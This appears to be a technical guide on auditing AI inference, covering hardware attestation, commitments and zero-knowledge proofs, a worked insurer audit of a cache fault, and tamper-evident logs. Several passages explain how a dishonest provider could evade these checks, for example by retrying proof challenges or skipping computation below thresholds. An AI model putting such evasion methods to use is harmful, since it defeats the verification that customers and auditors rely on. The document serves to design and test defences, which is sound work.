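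The table covers only the digests and signatures, but an auditor can establish more by reading the measured code. Suppose the insurer's provider publishes the source, the measured settings disable adapters and outside caches, and nothing in the code can change the weights after loading. Then the wrong adapter couldn't have run, and any reused state came from the same weights. If the attestation also matches, the auditor has good evidence for a log entry that reads "adapter: none".

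This works less well for a flexible service. The insurer's two adapters and their shared cache tier are legitimate features, so the code has to support them, and the attestation can't show which adapter a request used. The server would need to sign that separately. Using the earlier symbols, with $A$ for the adapter and $S'$ for a description of where the reused state came from, a fuller receipt could be

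$$\mathrm{Sign}\big(n,\; H(T),\; H(W),\; H(A),\; H(S'),\; H(P),\; R,\; H(y)\big)$$

None of the four designs signs all of these fields. The full set is a suggestion for what to ask of a provider, and it would need testing. The accuracy of each field would also depend on the code that fills it in. If the server hashed the adapter that the client requested instead of the one in memory, the signature would still verify, but the digest would be wrong.

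### What the auditor still has to trust

All the attestation designs rely on the hardware maker to measure correctly and keep its signing keys secret. Sometimes the hardware maker is also the host. Wang and Tian built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and Imamura points out that these rely on the hypervisor, the software that runs Amazon's virtual machines. The prototype therefore can't give an auditor evidence that is independent of Amazon.

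Physical access may be a bigger problem for audits than for ordinary customers, because the operator under audit may own the machines and have unlimited time with them. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, and cite recent research in which attackers extracted secrets from TEEs by placing a device on the memory connection. An operator that extracted an attestation key could sign false measurements. Renting the machines from a company unconnected with the operator reduces this risk, but the auditor then has to trust that company.

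Attested code can also have ordinary security flaws. NEAR AI, another TEE-based provider, ran the serving engine SGLang, which has a route for updating weights. An attacker can exploit the way this route handles incoming data to run code, so operators are supposed to protect it with a password, but NEAR AI hadn't set one. Miller reports that between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker got through a flaw in the company's proxy, reached an administrative route and ran malicious code. The launch measurement wouldn't have revealed this, because the server had started with the software it was supposed to run.

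The company teemoon had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images and flagged the missing password in August, but it missed the route that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of a component that both NEAR AI and Phala use. Phala had its own breach, on a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. An auditor should therefore check that the attestation came from the machine that answered and that the machine was running in production mode, and shouldn't assume that a provider advertising TEEs uses them for every request.

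Closed code makes review harder still. If the provider won't publish its software, the auditor can confirm that something with the expected digest is running, but not what it does. Imamura proposes a way around this using two public, measured programs:

1. A builder compiles the secret source code inside a TEE and signs the digests of the source and the finished program.
2. An auditing tool examines the same source inside a TEE and signs the source's digest with its findings.
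3. The verifier checks that both source digests match, and that the finished program's digest matches the one running on the server.

The verifier learns the findings without seeing the code. Imamura's prototype demonstrates the idea by running a simple security scanner on a Python script, which is far from auditing a serving engine. The developer could also run many audits and show only the favorable results, so the insurer should specify in advance which checks it wants, such as whether any code path can add text to the prompt after the server hashes it.

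Computing time is a smaller obstacle, at least in the published measurements.

| Design | Cost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AEX | About 0.5 ms to verify a simple response, 1 ms with a rewritten request | One machine, with a simulator instead of a model |
| Modelwrap | Loading takes about 80% longer; no slowdown afterwards | Fast disk with no data cached |
| KNOX | Under 1%, plus less than 7% for running in a TEE according to earlier benchmarks | Agents using models with 8 to 14 billion parameters |
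| Attested gateway | 0.44 ms of extra delay at the 95th percentile | One request at a time, measured in software |

Reviewing the code probably takes more work. Serving engines change often, and even a small software update changes the launch measurement, so somebody has to approve a new reference value every time.

### Who offers attested inference

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of twenty methods for governing AI systems in use, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of 22 May 2026. Google and Amazon offered trusted execution environments as general cloud infrastructure, but neither made them available through its model API. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference. Ansari rated attested inference "near-term", meaning roughly two to three years away, and attributed the delay more to product decisions than to missing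 technology.

The hail claim needs certificates that tie each output to its input, weights and TEE. Ansari was less optimistic about these. No provider offered them, and Ansari rated them "requires R&D", or roughly five to ten years away. That may be too pessimistic, because KNOX, published a month later, already signs those elements for open models with little overhead. But KNOX is still a research prototype, and Ansari's ratings depend on what providers have in production.

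Apple, Google and Meta run private AI services on this kind of hardware in production, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Such services can still be hard to audit. *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that Google's Private AI Compute is closed source, with no program file that outsiders can inspect.

Since Ansari's survey, the Canadian company Cohere has added confidential computing to its single-customer service, as Kerner (2026) reported in September in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*. Cohere plans to publish the full serving stack so that independent auditors can check it for logging and leaks. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published papers on the subject earlier. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team,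 lists trust boundaries, incidents and software updates among the open challenges.

An insurer that can use an open model can get attested inference today, mostly from smaller providers. If it depends on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, it will probably have to record the weights as "asserted by the provider" for now.

Most of these services are sold for privacy, which makes audits harder. A provider that promises not to keep prompts may have no record of the exchange when a customer disputes an answer six months later. The insurer should save the request, response, receipt and attestation, along with the nonce and the reference value it accepted at the time.

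## Asking for cryptographic proof of the computation

A provider of a closed model may refuse to show an auditor its weights, its hidden instructions or the model's reasoning. The auditor then can't replay the hail request, and hardware attestation requires trusting a chip maker. With cryptographic proofs, the provider can instead commit to a configuration in advance and later prove that an answer came from it, while keeping the configuration secret.

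### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. A provider can make one by hashing the data $m$ together with a random number $r$:

$$c = H(m \,\|\, r)$$

The provider publishes the commitment $c$, a hash of the data $m$ and a random number $r$, and keeps $m$ and $r$ secret. The hash prevents the provider from switching to different data later. The random number protects short texts, since without it an outsider could hash likely system prompts until one matched $c$. To open the commitment, the provider reveals $m$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute the hash.

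A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about committed data is true without opening the commitment. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) sets out the usual statement for a language model, in which the architecture, prompt, answer and commitment to the weights are public, and the weights are private.

Suppose a tiny model has secret weights $w = (2, 5)$, and the provider claims that its output $w \cdot x$ for the input $x = (3, 1)$ is 11. Arithmetic is modulo 101, so only remainders after division by 101 count. The provider has committed to $w$ with a type of commitment that lets anyone add committed values without opening them.

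1. The provider picks a random mask $m = (40, 7)$, commits to it, and sends $m \cdot x = 127$, which is 26 modulo 101.
2. The auditor sends a random challenge, say 10.
3. The provider returns $v = m + 10w = (60, 57)$.
4. The auditor computes $v \cdot x = 237$, which is 35. This should equal $26 + 10 \times 11 = 136$, which is also 35. The auditor also checks $v$ against the two commitments.

Because the mask is random, $v$ reveals nothing about $w$ beyond the output. If the provider had claimed 12, the last sum would have been 45 and the check would have failed. To pass the check with that false claim, the provider would have had to guess the challenge before sending its first number, a 1 in 101 chance. Real systems use far larger numbers. The provider must never reuse a mask, because subtracting one reply from another would expose the weights.

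Proving all of a language model's operations this way takes a lot of computing. A single pass through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, needs over 100 million multiplications, according to *NanoZK* (2026). Song notes that zkLLM, which proves every operation, took 803 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

The model in the proof also usually differs from the model on the server, because most of these systems prove a whole-number version of the model while real servers use floating-point numbers. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), whose largest test was on Llama-2-70B, the version in the proof agreed with the reference on the most likely token only about 85% of the time. An honest provider that served the floating-point model could therefore be unable to prove its own answer.

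### IMMACULATE

*IMMACULATE*, from February 2026, reduces the computation needed by requiring proofs for only a few requests, and handles rounding by measuring it. The provider commits to the logits of every response before the auditor reveals which requests were tests. The provider also publishes a hash of its full-precision model in advance.

For an audited request, the provider runs the full-precision model over the tokens of the original answer, much as the verifier does in Token-DiFR. The provider then proves how far the committed logits were from the recomputed ones at each step. The auditor sees these distances but not the weights. The proof also covers the reported token count, so the provider can't bill for reasoning tokens that the model never generated.

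The main distance measure is the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. The table shows how often it exceeded 0.1.

| Claimed model | Honest 16-bit service | 8-bit service | Smaller model substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% of steps | 1.7% | 11% (8 billion parameters) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% (14 billion parameters) |

These differences are clear over thousands of requests but much less clear for a single one. When the threshold was set to flag an estimated one in 100,000 honest requests, the test flagged 42% to 99% of answers from a substituted model but only 1.3% to 10.3% of 8-bit answers. If the hail answer passed, the auditor would learn almost nothing about the precision used to compute it.

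The test provides much stronger evidence about the service. The paper suggests about 3,000 audits a day, with at most three flags allowed. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects 1% of those. Each audit then has a 0.001 probability of raising a flag, which gives an average of three flags a day. The provider has about a 35% chance of exceeding the limit on any given day. If the days are independent, its chance of passing 30 days in a row is about two in a million.

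That calculation depends on the false-alarm rate, which the researchers had to extrapolate because they tested only a few thousand requests and saw no false alarms. If the true rate were one in 1,000, an honest provider would also get about three flags a day and would look just like the cheating one.

Recording and committing to the logits reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1%. Auditing a request took 400 to 900 times as long as answering it. At 900 times, 3,000 audits take about as much time as 2.7 million ordinary answers, which is manageable for a service with a billion requests a day but not for a small host. The prototype ran the check inside an Intel TDX enclave instead of producing zero-knowledge proofs, so its results still depend on trusting Intel. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that dependence but require more computation.

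IMMACULATE assumes that the provider wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. The hidden intervention that Anthropic planned for Claude Fable 5 would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, so a day's 3,000 audits would have included roughly one affected request. The paper also treats the customer's prompt as the model's whole input and doesn't discuss the provider's system prompt. A provider that uses one would have to add it to the committed configuration.

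### How FlashProve-Next proves one answer

FlashProve-Next, which Song released in November 2026, works on individual answers. The provider commits in advance to its configuration, including the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, by publishing an identifier called model_id. A separate one-time proof shows that the committed weights are well formed.

1. The server answers the request in its normal floating-point arithmetic and records the numbers going into each large matrix multiplication and attention step.
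2. When the answer is complete, the provider commits to this record.
3. A random challenge selects parts of the computation, with expensive parts more likely to come up. The challenge depends on the visible answer, so the provider can't choose the answer after seeing which parts it must prove.
4. For each selected part, the provider proves that the recorded output follows from the recorded input and the committed weights, within a set allowance for rounding.
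5. For each selected token, it proves that the committed sampling rule could have chosen that token.

The samples come from three pools: computation on the input, computation during generation, and the choice of tokens. Cheating would be easier with a single pool. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, generation is only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could generate the whole answer with a model that needs less compute and the other 95% of the pool would still be correct.

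A host can produce activation fingerprints for text it has edited. The fifth step addresses this weakness by also requiring the text to fit the committed rule and its secret random key. The client adds a fresh random number to each request, so the provider can't return an old answer with its old proof.

### Why each pool needs 105 samples

Suppose at least half of the computation in a pool is wrong. One random sample misses the wrong part with probability at most one half, so $k$ samples all miss it with probability at most $2^{-k}$. With forty samples, the chance that one bad proof passes is at most $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion.

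But the provider can try more than once. To let anyone check a proof without talking to the provider, FlashProve-Next computes the challenge by hashing the provider's commitments. A cheating provider can change a random number in a commitment, get a new challenge, and repeat until every sample lands on correct work. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts over the life of the service. The number of samples must therefore satisfy

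$$2^{64} \times 2^{-k} \le 2^{-40}$$

which gives $k \ge 104$. Song reserves half of the permitted failure probability for weaknesses elsewhere in the proof, so the sampling has to meet $2^{-41}$, and $k$ becomes 105. In other words, 40 samples cover a single attempt, 64 cover the retries and one covers the reserve. Three pools need 315.

For a general threshold $\sigma$ and a number of attempts $Q$, with $\varepsilon$ as the sampling's share of the failure probability, the formula is

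$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(Q/\varepsilon)}{-\ln(1-\sigma)} \right\rceil$$

| Threshold | Samples per pool | Total | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

If an auditor supplies an unpredictable seed after the provider has committed, retrying becomes much harder. Song's version allows for $2^{30}$ attempts and a failure probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. It needs 51 samples per pool, or 153 in total.

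### Tests and costs

Song's fastest full proof took 450 seconds on a GPU. It covered an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and used the weaker 153-sample mode. The only full proof with 315 samples took over an hour, but it ran on a less powerful GPU with an earlier version of the prover.

| Model | Samples | GPU | Total time to produce the proof | Time to check it on a processor |
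|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 153 | RTX 6000D | 570 s, including 450 s of proving | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | RTX 6000D | 273 s, including 160 s of proving | 7.2 s |

The Qwen3-4B test shows that the software can handle a larger model, but six samples give little security. If two came from each of the three pools, a pool that was half wrong would pass a quarter of the time. Song also tested a component on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the proof took 1.49 seconds. That test made some of the weights public and didn't tie the calculation to the served answer, so it is weak evidence of the resources a full proof would need at that size.

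The 570 seconds is about 103 times as long as the model took to write the answer. Song therefore suggests committing to every response but proving only about 1% of them, so that proving would take about as much computation as serving. Recording the computation also slowed the server by 1% to 13% on Qwen3-4B, depending on the load.

In 14 tests, the verifier accepted the one honest proof and rejected all 13 attacks, which included 4-bit weights, skipped layers, a shortened context and an altered hidden prompt. Honest computation stayed within the rounding allowance in about 1.85 million checks of matrix multiplications and related steps on five models. But the server has to be set up correctly. With a default setting in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, 2,268 of 3,024 checked results in two types of layer were outside the allowance. Changing that setting and the precision of the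 logits reduced throughput by up to 2.7%.

### What can pass below the threshold

Song states that, at the default threshold, a provider may skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every response without violating the guarantee. The provider would still risk failing the proof, because a single bad sample is enough, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that a sample will find the problem.

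This matters when a dispute is about one word. Suppose the hail answer has 30 tokens and the host replaced "includes" with "excludes" at a point where the scores weren't close. The chance that 105 draws all miss that token is

$$\left(\tfrac{29}{30}\right)^{105} \approx 2.8\%$$

so a host that can generate new challenges would need about 35 attempts on average. With a seed from the auditor it might get only one, but that mode makes 51 draws from the pool, and the chance of missing the token is about 18%. A customer with a single disputed answer would do better to ask for a proof of every token choice, which Song's default design doesn't provide.

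The rounding allowance also leaves room for cheating on long prompts. Song calculated how much attention work an ideal cheater could skip on Qwen3-4B without exceeding the allowance. With 32,768 tokens, the cheater could avoid 33% to 37% of all computation, even with an extra check on attention. A real cheater would have to predict which tokens would receive little attention, so could probably skip less.

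### A committed prompt can remain secret

Suppose the host's hidden instructions include "Recommend our premium policy where relevant", and the host commits to them before launch. Every proof then verifies, so the insurer has good evidence that the model used the committed prompt when it answered the hail question, but doesn't know that the prompt contains this sentence. Under the four statuses, the prompt's identity is bound to the request by evidence, while its wording is at best asserted by the provider.

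Proof that a prompt hasn't changed is still useful. With a system like this, xAI would have had to publish a new model_id after the unapproved change to Grok's instructions, or its proofs would have failed. Two customers can compare model_ids to check that they had the same configuration. If the insurer's approval tests came with proofs under the same model_id as the hail answer, the insurer would know that it had tested the configuration it later used.

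But a new model_id doesn't reveal what changed. Song deliberately makes weight updates and prompt updates look the same from outside, so an outsider can't tell a new model from a reworded prompt. The identifier also doesn't show that the committed model is large or good. *Hollow-LLM Attack* shows that weights can be arranged so that a nominally large model does very little computation and still produces valid proofs.

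The auditor can read the hidden prompt only if the provider discloses it, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor can then check that the disclosed text matches the commitment. In FlashProve-Next, a single commitment covers both the prompt and the secret key for sampling, so opening that commitment would reveal both. An auditor should ask the provider for a separate commitment to the prompt, which the provider can open without exposing the key.

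### Cached state and text from other models

FlashProve-Next samples cached prefixes too. When the server reuses state, the computation that produced it stays in the input pool at full weight, even if an earlier proof covered it. If the server used adapter A's state for a request that should have used adapter B, the recorded numbers wouldn't follow from the committed weights, and any sample that included them would fail.

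The 50% threshold applies here too. In the adapter experiment described earlier, 33 tokens of state from the wrong adapter lowered accuracy. In a 700-token prompt, those tokens would be roughly 5% of the input pool, far below the threshold. All 105 samples would miss them only about 0.5% of the time, so an honest provider with a faulty cache would very likely notice that it couldn't prove the answer, but a dishonest provider could keep trying until the samples missed them.

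A larger gap is that version 1 of FlashProve-Next doesn't cover text written by other models. It also excludes compacted conversations and the decisions of separate safety classifiers. Song suggests giving each of those models its own model_id. The insurer would then need two proofs for an answer based on a compacted conversation, one for the summary and one for the answer. Even with both, the insurer would know which model wrote the summary but not whether the summary was complete.

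### Cheaper schemes for open models

If the weights are public, the auditor can use methods that need less computation. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the model's activations before the auditor chooses which layers to check. The auditor then recomputes selected values from the public weights, which doesn't require a GPU. For LLaMA2-13B, the method added 0.97% to the provider's time and 0.12% on the auditor's side, and detected 96.02% of the attacks tested.

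Always checking the most influential layers left 3.98% of attacks both undetected and able to change the output, but a provider that knew the policy could alter all the other layers without being noticed. Choosing layers at random kept the provider from knowing which ones would go unchecked, but raised the share of undetected attacks that could change the output to 10.62%. The scheme also depends on a one-time setup that uses secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

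*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has others rerun the work in networks where many independent machines serve a model. Randomly chosen verifiers that hold the model and have put down a deposit process the finished answer in one parallel pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token. Each verifier commits to its results before a random draw decides which numbers it must reveal, so it can't skip the work and copy another verifier. Because verifiers recompute the state, they can also detect a machine that reused old state or invented it, which the paper lists as a threat.

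Wang and colleagues report that verification takes 0.78% of inference time. Their timings suggest about 2.6%, with 33 milliseconds of verification for 1,278 milliseconds of inference. Either figure is small. The requirement that most verifiers in the whole network be honest is harder to meet.

| Scheme | What the auditor has to trust | Who needs the weights | How much it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
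| IMMACULATE | Intel's hardware, in the prototype, and that the provider can't recognise audits | Only the provider | All of each audited answer, for a small sample of requests |
| FlashProve-Next | The cryptography and the proof software | Only the provider | Random samples of one answer, with a guarantee above the threshold |
| TensorCommitments | The one-time setup | Provider and auditor | Selected layers |
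| VeriLLM | An honest majority of verifiers | Everyone who runs or checks the model | The whole answer, rerun by a few verifiers |

Only the first two suit a closed model. Song has machine-checked much of the mathematics behind FlashProve-Next, but not the link between that mathematics and the code that builds the proofs, so an auditor would still need someone to review the code.

The insurer can ask for commitments before proofs become affordable. A provider could store a commitment to its hidden prompt and model version with every response at almost no cost, and open it if a customer disputes the answer. This would stop the provider from changing its account later, but it wouldn't prove that the server had used the committed prompt.

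## A worked audit of which channels remain unchecked

In this invented case, an insurer runs an open-weight model on its own servers. It uses the two adapters from the earlier example, A for standard policies and B for budget policies, which don't cover hail. Any worker can apply either adapter, and all the workers share a cache tier. At 11:20 on 3 November 2026, a budget customer asked the insurer's assistant, "Does my policy cover hail?" It answered, "Yes. Your policy covers hail damage to the roof." The customer paid a roofer, the insurer refused the claim, and the customer produced a screenshot.

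The insurer explains that its approved system made an ordinary mistake. If adapter B was at fault, the insurer needs to retrain it. If something went wrong in the servers, other customers may have received bad answers too.

### The claim and the first two records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a claim auditable when four things are settled before the verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. For this dispute, the claim could read: "Model M at 16-bit precision, with adapter B and temperature 0.2, produced this answer from version 12 of the instructions, two paragraphs of the storm guide and the customer's question, and from nothing else."

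The decision rule follows Zhao's. The auditor judges the claim contradicted if there is evidence that any part of it is false, supported only if there is evidence for every channel, and undecidable otherwise. If the claim is undecidable, the auditor names the missing record.

The auditor starts with two records. A hash check at 08:00 that day matched the base model's files, including the tokenizer and chat template, to the developer's signed manifest. The prompt log has an entry for every request the application sent. The application writes each entry after retrieving documents and before calling the server.

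The insurer is also the host, so "asserted" in the table means the insurer's staff or software supplied the value. The claim under audit doesn't count as an assertion about a channel, because otherwise no channel could be unchecked.

| Channel | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | Asserted | The files matched at 08:00, but only the insurer says the server was using them at 11:20 |
| Adapters | Asserted | The log names adapter B as requested; the manifest doesn't cover adapters |
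| Precision and compiled code | Unchecked | Neither record mentions them |
| Hidden instructions | Unchecked | The server could add text after the application writes the log |
| Template and tokenizer | Asserted | The manifest covers the files, but not whether the server used them |
| Retrieved text | Asserted | The insurer's application logged both paragraphs |
| Truncation | Unchecked | The log holds the text before any shortening |
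| Cached state | Unchecked | The log gives a count of 640 cached tokens but not their origin |
| Changes to activations | Unchecked | Neither record mentions them |
| Logit and sampling rules | Asserted | The log holds the requested settings |
| Routing | Asserted | The server returned the expected model name |
| Hardware and batch conditions | Unchecked | Neither record mentions them |

Six channels are asserted, six are unchecked, and none is bound to the answer. Both records are accurate, and the insurer has hidden nothing.

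### Adding five pieces of evidence

The auditor first gets the final token IDs, 702 for the input and 11 for the answer. Rendering the logged messages with the developer's template gives the same 702 input IDs. If the list of IDs is accurate, this match rules out an added instruction or a missing page. But the insurer's server wrote the list, so the auditor still has only the insurer's claim about the four channels that affect the input text.

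The adapter and build identity consists of a digest of adapter B's matrices, a digest of the software image, and the number formats in use. Knowing the build lets the auditor read its source code, which shows that the shared cache's keys leave out the adapter. Song and colleagues found the same omission in real connectors. The system could therefore have mixed up the adapters, but the auditor can't tell from the code whether it did.

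The cache record shows that worker 7 took the state for 640 input tokens from the shared tier. Worker 3 had computed it at 10:41 with adapter A. Worker 7 had restarted at 10:55, so its local cache was nearly empty. Cached state is now "asserted", and the asserted value contradicts the claim. The auditor can give this entry more weight than most of the insurer's statements because it counts against the insurer. A similar assumption in Zhao's model is that an audited party may omit actions from its records but doesn't invent them.

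The replay starts with the declared configuration and no reused state. At the first position of the answer, "No" has a logit 3.0 higher than "Yes". At temperature 0.2,

$$\frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{No}}} = e^{-3.0/0.2} \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}$$

so the declared configuration would begin its answer with "Yes" about once in three million attempts, averaged over all possible seeds. This result doesn't depend on the insurer's honesty, because the auditor took the configuration from the claim and the answer from the customer's screenshot. If the insurer had falsified the token IDs, the claim would be false for that reason instead.

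Two more replays, run to find the cause, both reproduce all 11 tokens of the answer. One uses adapter A's state for the first 640 tokens and adapter B for the rest, and the other uses adapter A throughout. The replays therefore can't show whether the system wrongly reused state or ran the entire request on the wrong adapter, so the adapter's status stays at "asserted".

The auditor also replays 300 random requests that worker 7 answered that day without reused state, and all 300 pass. With a perfect test, this would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such requests deviate. But the answers are short. If 4-bit weights match 92% of tokens, as they did for one model in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, an 11-token answer would match completely 40% of the time. The test would then recognise at most 60% of affected answers, and the bound rises to about 1.7%:

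$$(1 - 0.6 \times 0.017)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

Finally, the insurer produces an attestation, saved when worker 7 started, that covers the software image and a signing key. The worker used that key to sign a receipt for each answer, with digests of the input and output tokens. The digests match the token IDs the auditor already has. Without the receipts, the attestation would describe only the machine and wouldn't change any status for this answer. Few operators have such receipts, so most audits would have to stop at the replay.

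| Evidence | Status changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final token IDs | Hidden instructions and truncation: unchecked to asserted | 2.9 KB per request, and the IDs reveal the customer's text |
| Adapter and build identity | Precision and compiled code: unchecked to asserted | 1.06 seconds to hash a 40 MB adapter the first time, in Song and colleagues' tests, plus time to read the code |
| Cache record | Cached state: unchecked to asserted | About 400 bytes per request |
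| Replay | Weights, sampling rules, and precision and code: asserted to sampled. Activations: unchecked to sampled | A trusted copy of the model and roughly 200,000 tokens of computation |
| Attestation with receipts | Hidden instructions, template, retrieved text, truncation and routing: asserted to bound. Precision and code: sampled to bound | A few per cent more computing, a code review, and preparation before the dispute |

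After all five, the twelve channels stand as follows.

| Final status | Channels | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bound to the request | Precision and compiled code, hidden instructions, template and tokenizer, retrieved text, truncation, routing | The attested code may compute a digest from the wrong data |
| Checked by sampling | Weights, activations, logit and sampling rules | The sample could miss a rare fault |
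| Asserted by the provider | Adapters, cached state | The insurer's record may be wrong about which adapter ran, or where the state came from |
| Unchecked | Hardware and batch conditions | Nobody recorded which other requests shared the batch |

The batch is very unlikely to have mattered here, because rounding differences are normally far smaller than 3.0.

### What to ask for first

The best order for requesting the evidence depends on how quickly each item disappears and what the next step needs.

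1. Ask for the cache record on the first day, and ask the insurer to stop deleting logs. The information about a block's origin may disappear when the server discards the block.
2. Ask for the token IDs next. Nobody can replay the request without them.
3. Ask for the adapter and build identity. The replay needs these too, but the files usually stay in a registry for months.
4. Run the replay, beginning with the declared configuration. If it reproduces the answer, the case for a server fault becomes much weaker.
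5. Check the attestation last. The insurer can't create one for a past answer, so the auditor should ask at the start whether it exists, but reviewing the attested code takes the most work.

An auditor who only has to test the claim can stop after the fourth step, because the claim has already failed. Zhao proves that one well-evidenced exception can contradict a claim about an agent's actions, while supporting the claim requires records that would have revealed any exception. The attestation is worth the extra work if the insurer wants to clear the other channels.

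### The record that would have settled the dispute

The audit still leaves open whether adapter A computed only the reused state or the whole answer. The server could have settled this by writing and signing the following record when it finished the answer.

| Field | Value in this case | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Request ID, time and nonce | r-8123, 11:20:07, random number | Which answer the record describes |
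| Worker, device and batch | Worker 7, GPU model, IDs of 14 other requests | Routing, hardware and batch conditions |
| Input token IDs | 702 IDs | Hidden instructions, template, retrieved text and truncation |
| Digest of any processed image | None | What an image placeholder stood for |
| Digest of the loaded weights | Model M, measured at 10:56 | Which weights the server loaded |
| Adapter digest and strength | Adapter B, strength 16 | Which adapter processed the new tokens |
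| Build digest and number formats | Image digest, bfloat16 | Precision and compiled code |
| Origin of each reused block | Adapter A, worker 3, 10:41 | Whether the cached state was valid |
| Changes to activations | None, for new tokens or reused blocks | Steering |
| Applied settings, rule digests and seed | Temperature 0.2, no extra rules, seed 90417 | Sampling, and an exact replay |
| Output token IDs and top 20 logits | 11 IDs with their candidates | Later edits, and some logit rules |
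| Previous record's hash, and signature | Signed with worker 7's attested key | Who wrote the record, and whether anyone changed it |

Together, the adapter digest and the origin of the reused blocks would have answered the open question. If the digest was "B" and the origin was "A", as in the table, the cache was at fault. This conclusion holds only if the software recorded the adapter it applied, not the one the request named.

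### What a tamper-evident log protects

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a wider record that covers a model's whole life. It links technical events, such as a change of serving configuration, to human decisions, such as an approval or a waiver. For the insurer, it could show who approved the shared cache and whether anybody had waived a test. The paper's example software for live requests stores the response time and hashes of the request and response. It doesn't capture the adapter or the origin of cached state by default, though the event format has a free-form field where an operator could record them.

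Their log is tamper-evident because each entry's hash includes the previous one, as in AEX's output chain. If somebody edits entry 50, that hash and every later one stop matching. But a person who controls the storage can edit entry 50 and recompute everything after it. *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges this problem for a similar log and suggests regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere outside the operator's control. Publishing hashes also helps detect deletions from the end of the log. A chain with its last ten entries removed still verifies unless someone outside has kept a hash from one of those entries, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain shows whether anybody has truncated it.

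An older defence protects entries written before a break-in. *VCT* (2026), a paper on verifiable records of chatbot conversations, traces it to Schneier and Kelsey, who combined hash chains with changing keys. After each entry, the logger derives a new key from the old one, which it then erases, so an intruder who takes over at noon can't forge the morning's entries. This does little against an operator who was dishonest from the beginning.

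None of these methods ensures that an entry is accurate. If the insurer's server had written the wrong adapter name, the chain would have preserved the error.

A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but a mail gateway that another team runs shows four from the same account. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent program's own log. A hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28.

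The insurer can make the same comparison because an outside company runs its chat window. That company counted 4,212 questions on 3 November, but the server's chain has records for only 4,209. The log is therefore incomplete, and any count of affected customers based on it is a minimum. The company's count doesn't show how the server answered the three missing questions.

Ojewale and colleagues point out that even a complete log gives only the order of events. Worker 7 restarted shortly before the wrong answer, but the auditor needed a replay to find out whether reused state could have produced that answer.

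### Weighing detail against privacy and storage

The record above takes about 4 KB. At 4,212 requests a day, six months of records would fill about 3 GB, which is very little. Saving the reused state itself would be much more expensive. Suppose the model has 32 layers and stores 8 keys and 8 values per token in each, with 128 two-byte numbers in every key or value. The 640 tokens then need

$$640 \times 32 \times (8 + 8) \times 128 \times 2 \approx 84 \text{ million bytes}$$

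or about 350 GB a day if every request reused that much. The insurer should therefore record the origin of every reused block and save the state itself for only a small sample. Other bulky data, such as logits, could have a deletion deadline, as in *IMMACULATE*.

Privacy is the harder problem. Ojewale and colleagues prefer metadata to raw text, and suggest logging hashes that point to fuller records with stricter access. That is sensible for routine monitoring, but this audit would have failed if the insurer had kept only hashes, because nobody can rerun the model without the original text.

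As a workable compromise, the insurer can hash the token IDs together with a random number, put the hash in the chain, and keep the IDs and the number in a separate encrypted store. When the retention period ends, the insurer deletes the IDs and the number, and the chain still verifies. As in a commitment, the random number stops anyone from identifying a question by guessing.

The insurer must also decide how long to keep the records. A customer may not discover a wrong answer about hail until the next storm, so the retention period should probably follow the deadline for disputing a claim. Keeping every customer's questions for years would need a strong justification. The insurer could keep the full IDs for a shorter time and preserve individual records once a dispute begins.

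### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act does not require this record. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation. Article 12 sets a minimum list of fields, including the time of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention token IDs, adapters, software builds or cached state.

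An operator could argue that tracing a risk requires some of these fields. The aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* guide interprets Article 12 broadly, as a reason to keep an inference log with metadata, dataset identifiers, and a run ID for the process that produced the model. An insurer could keep all of these records and still not know which adapter computed its cached state.

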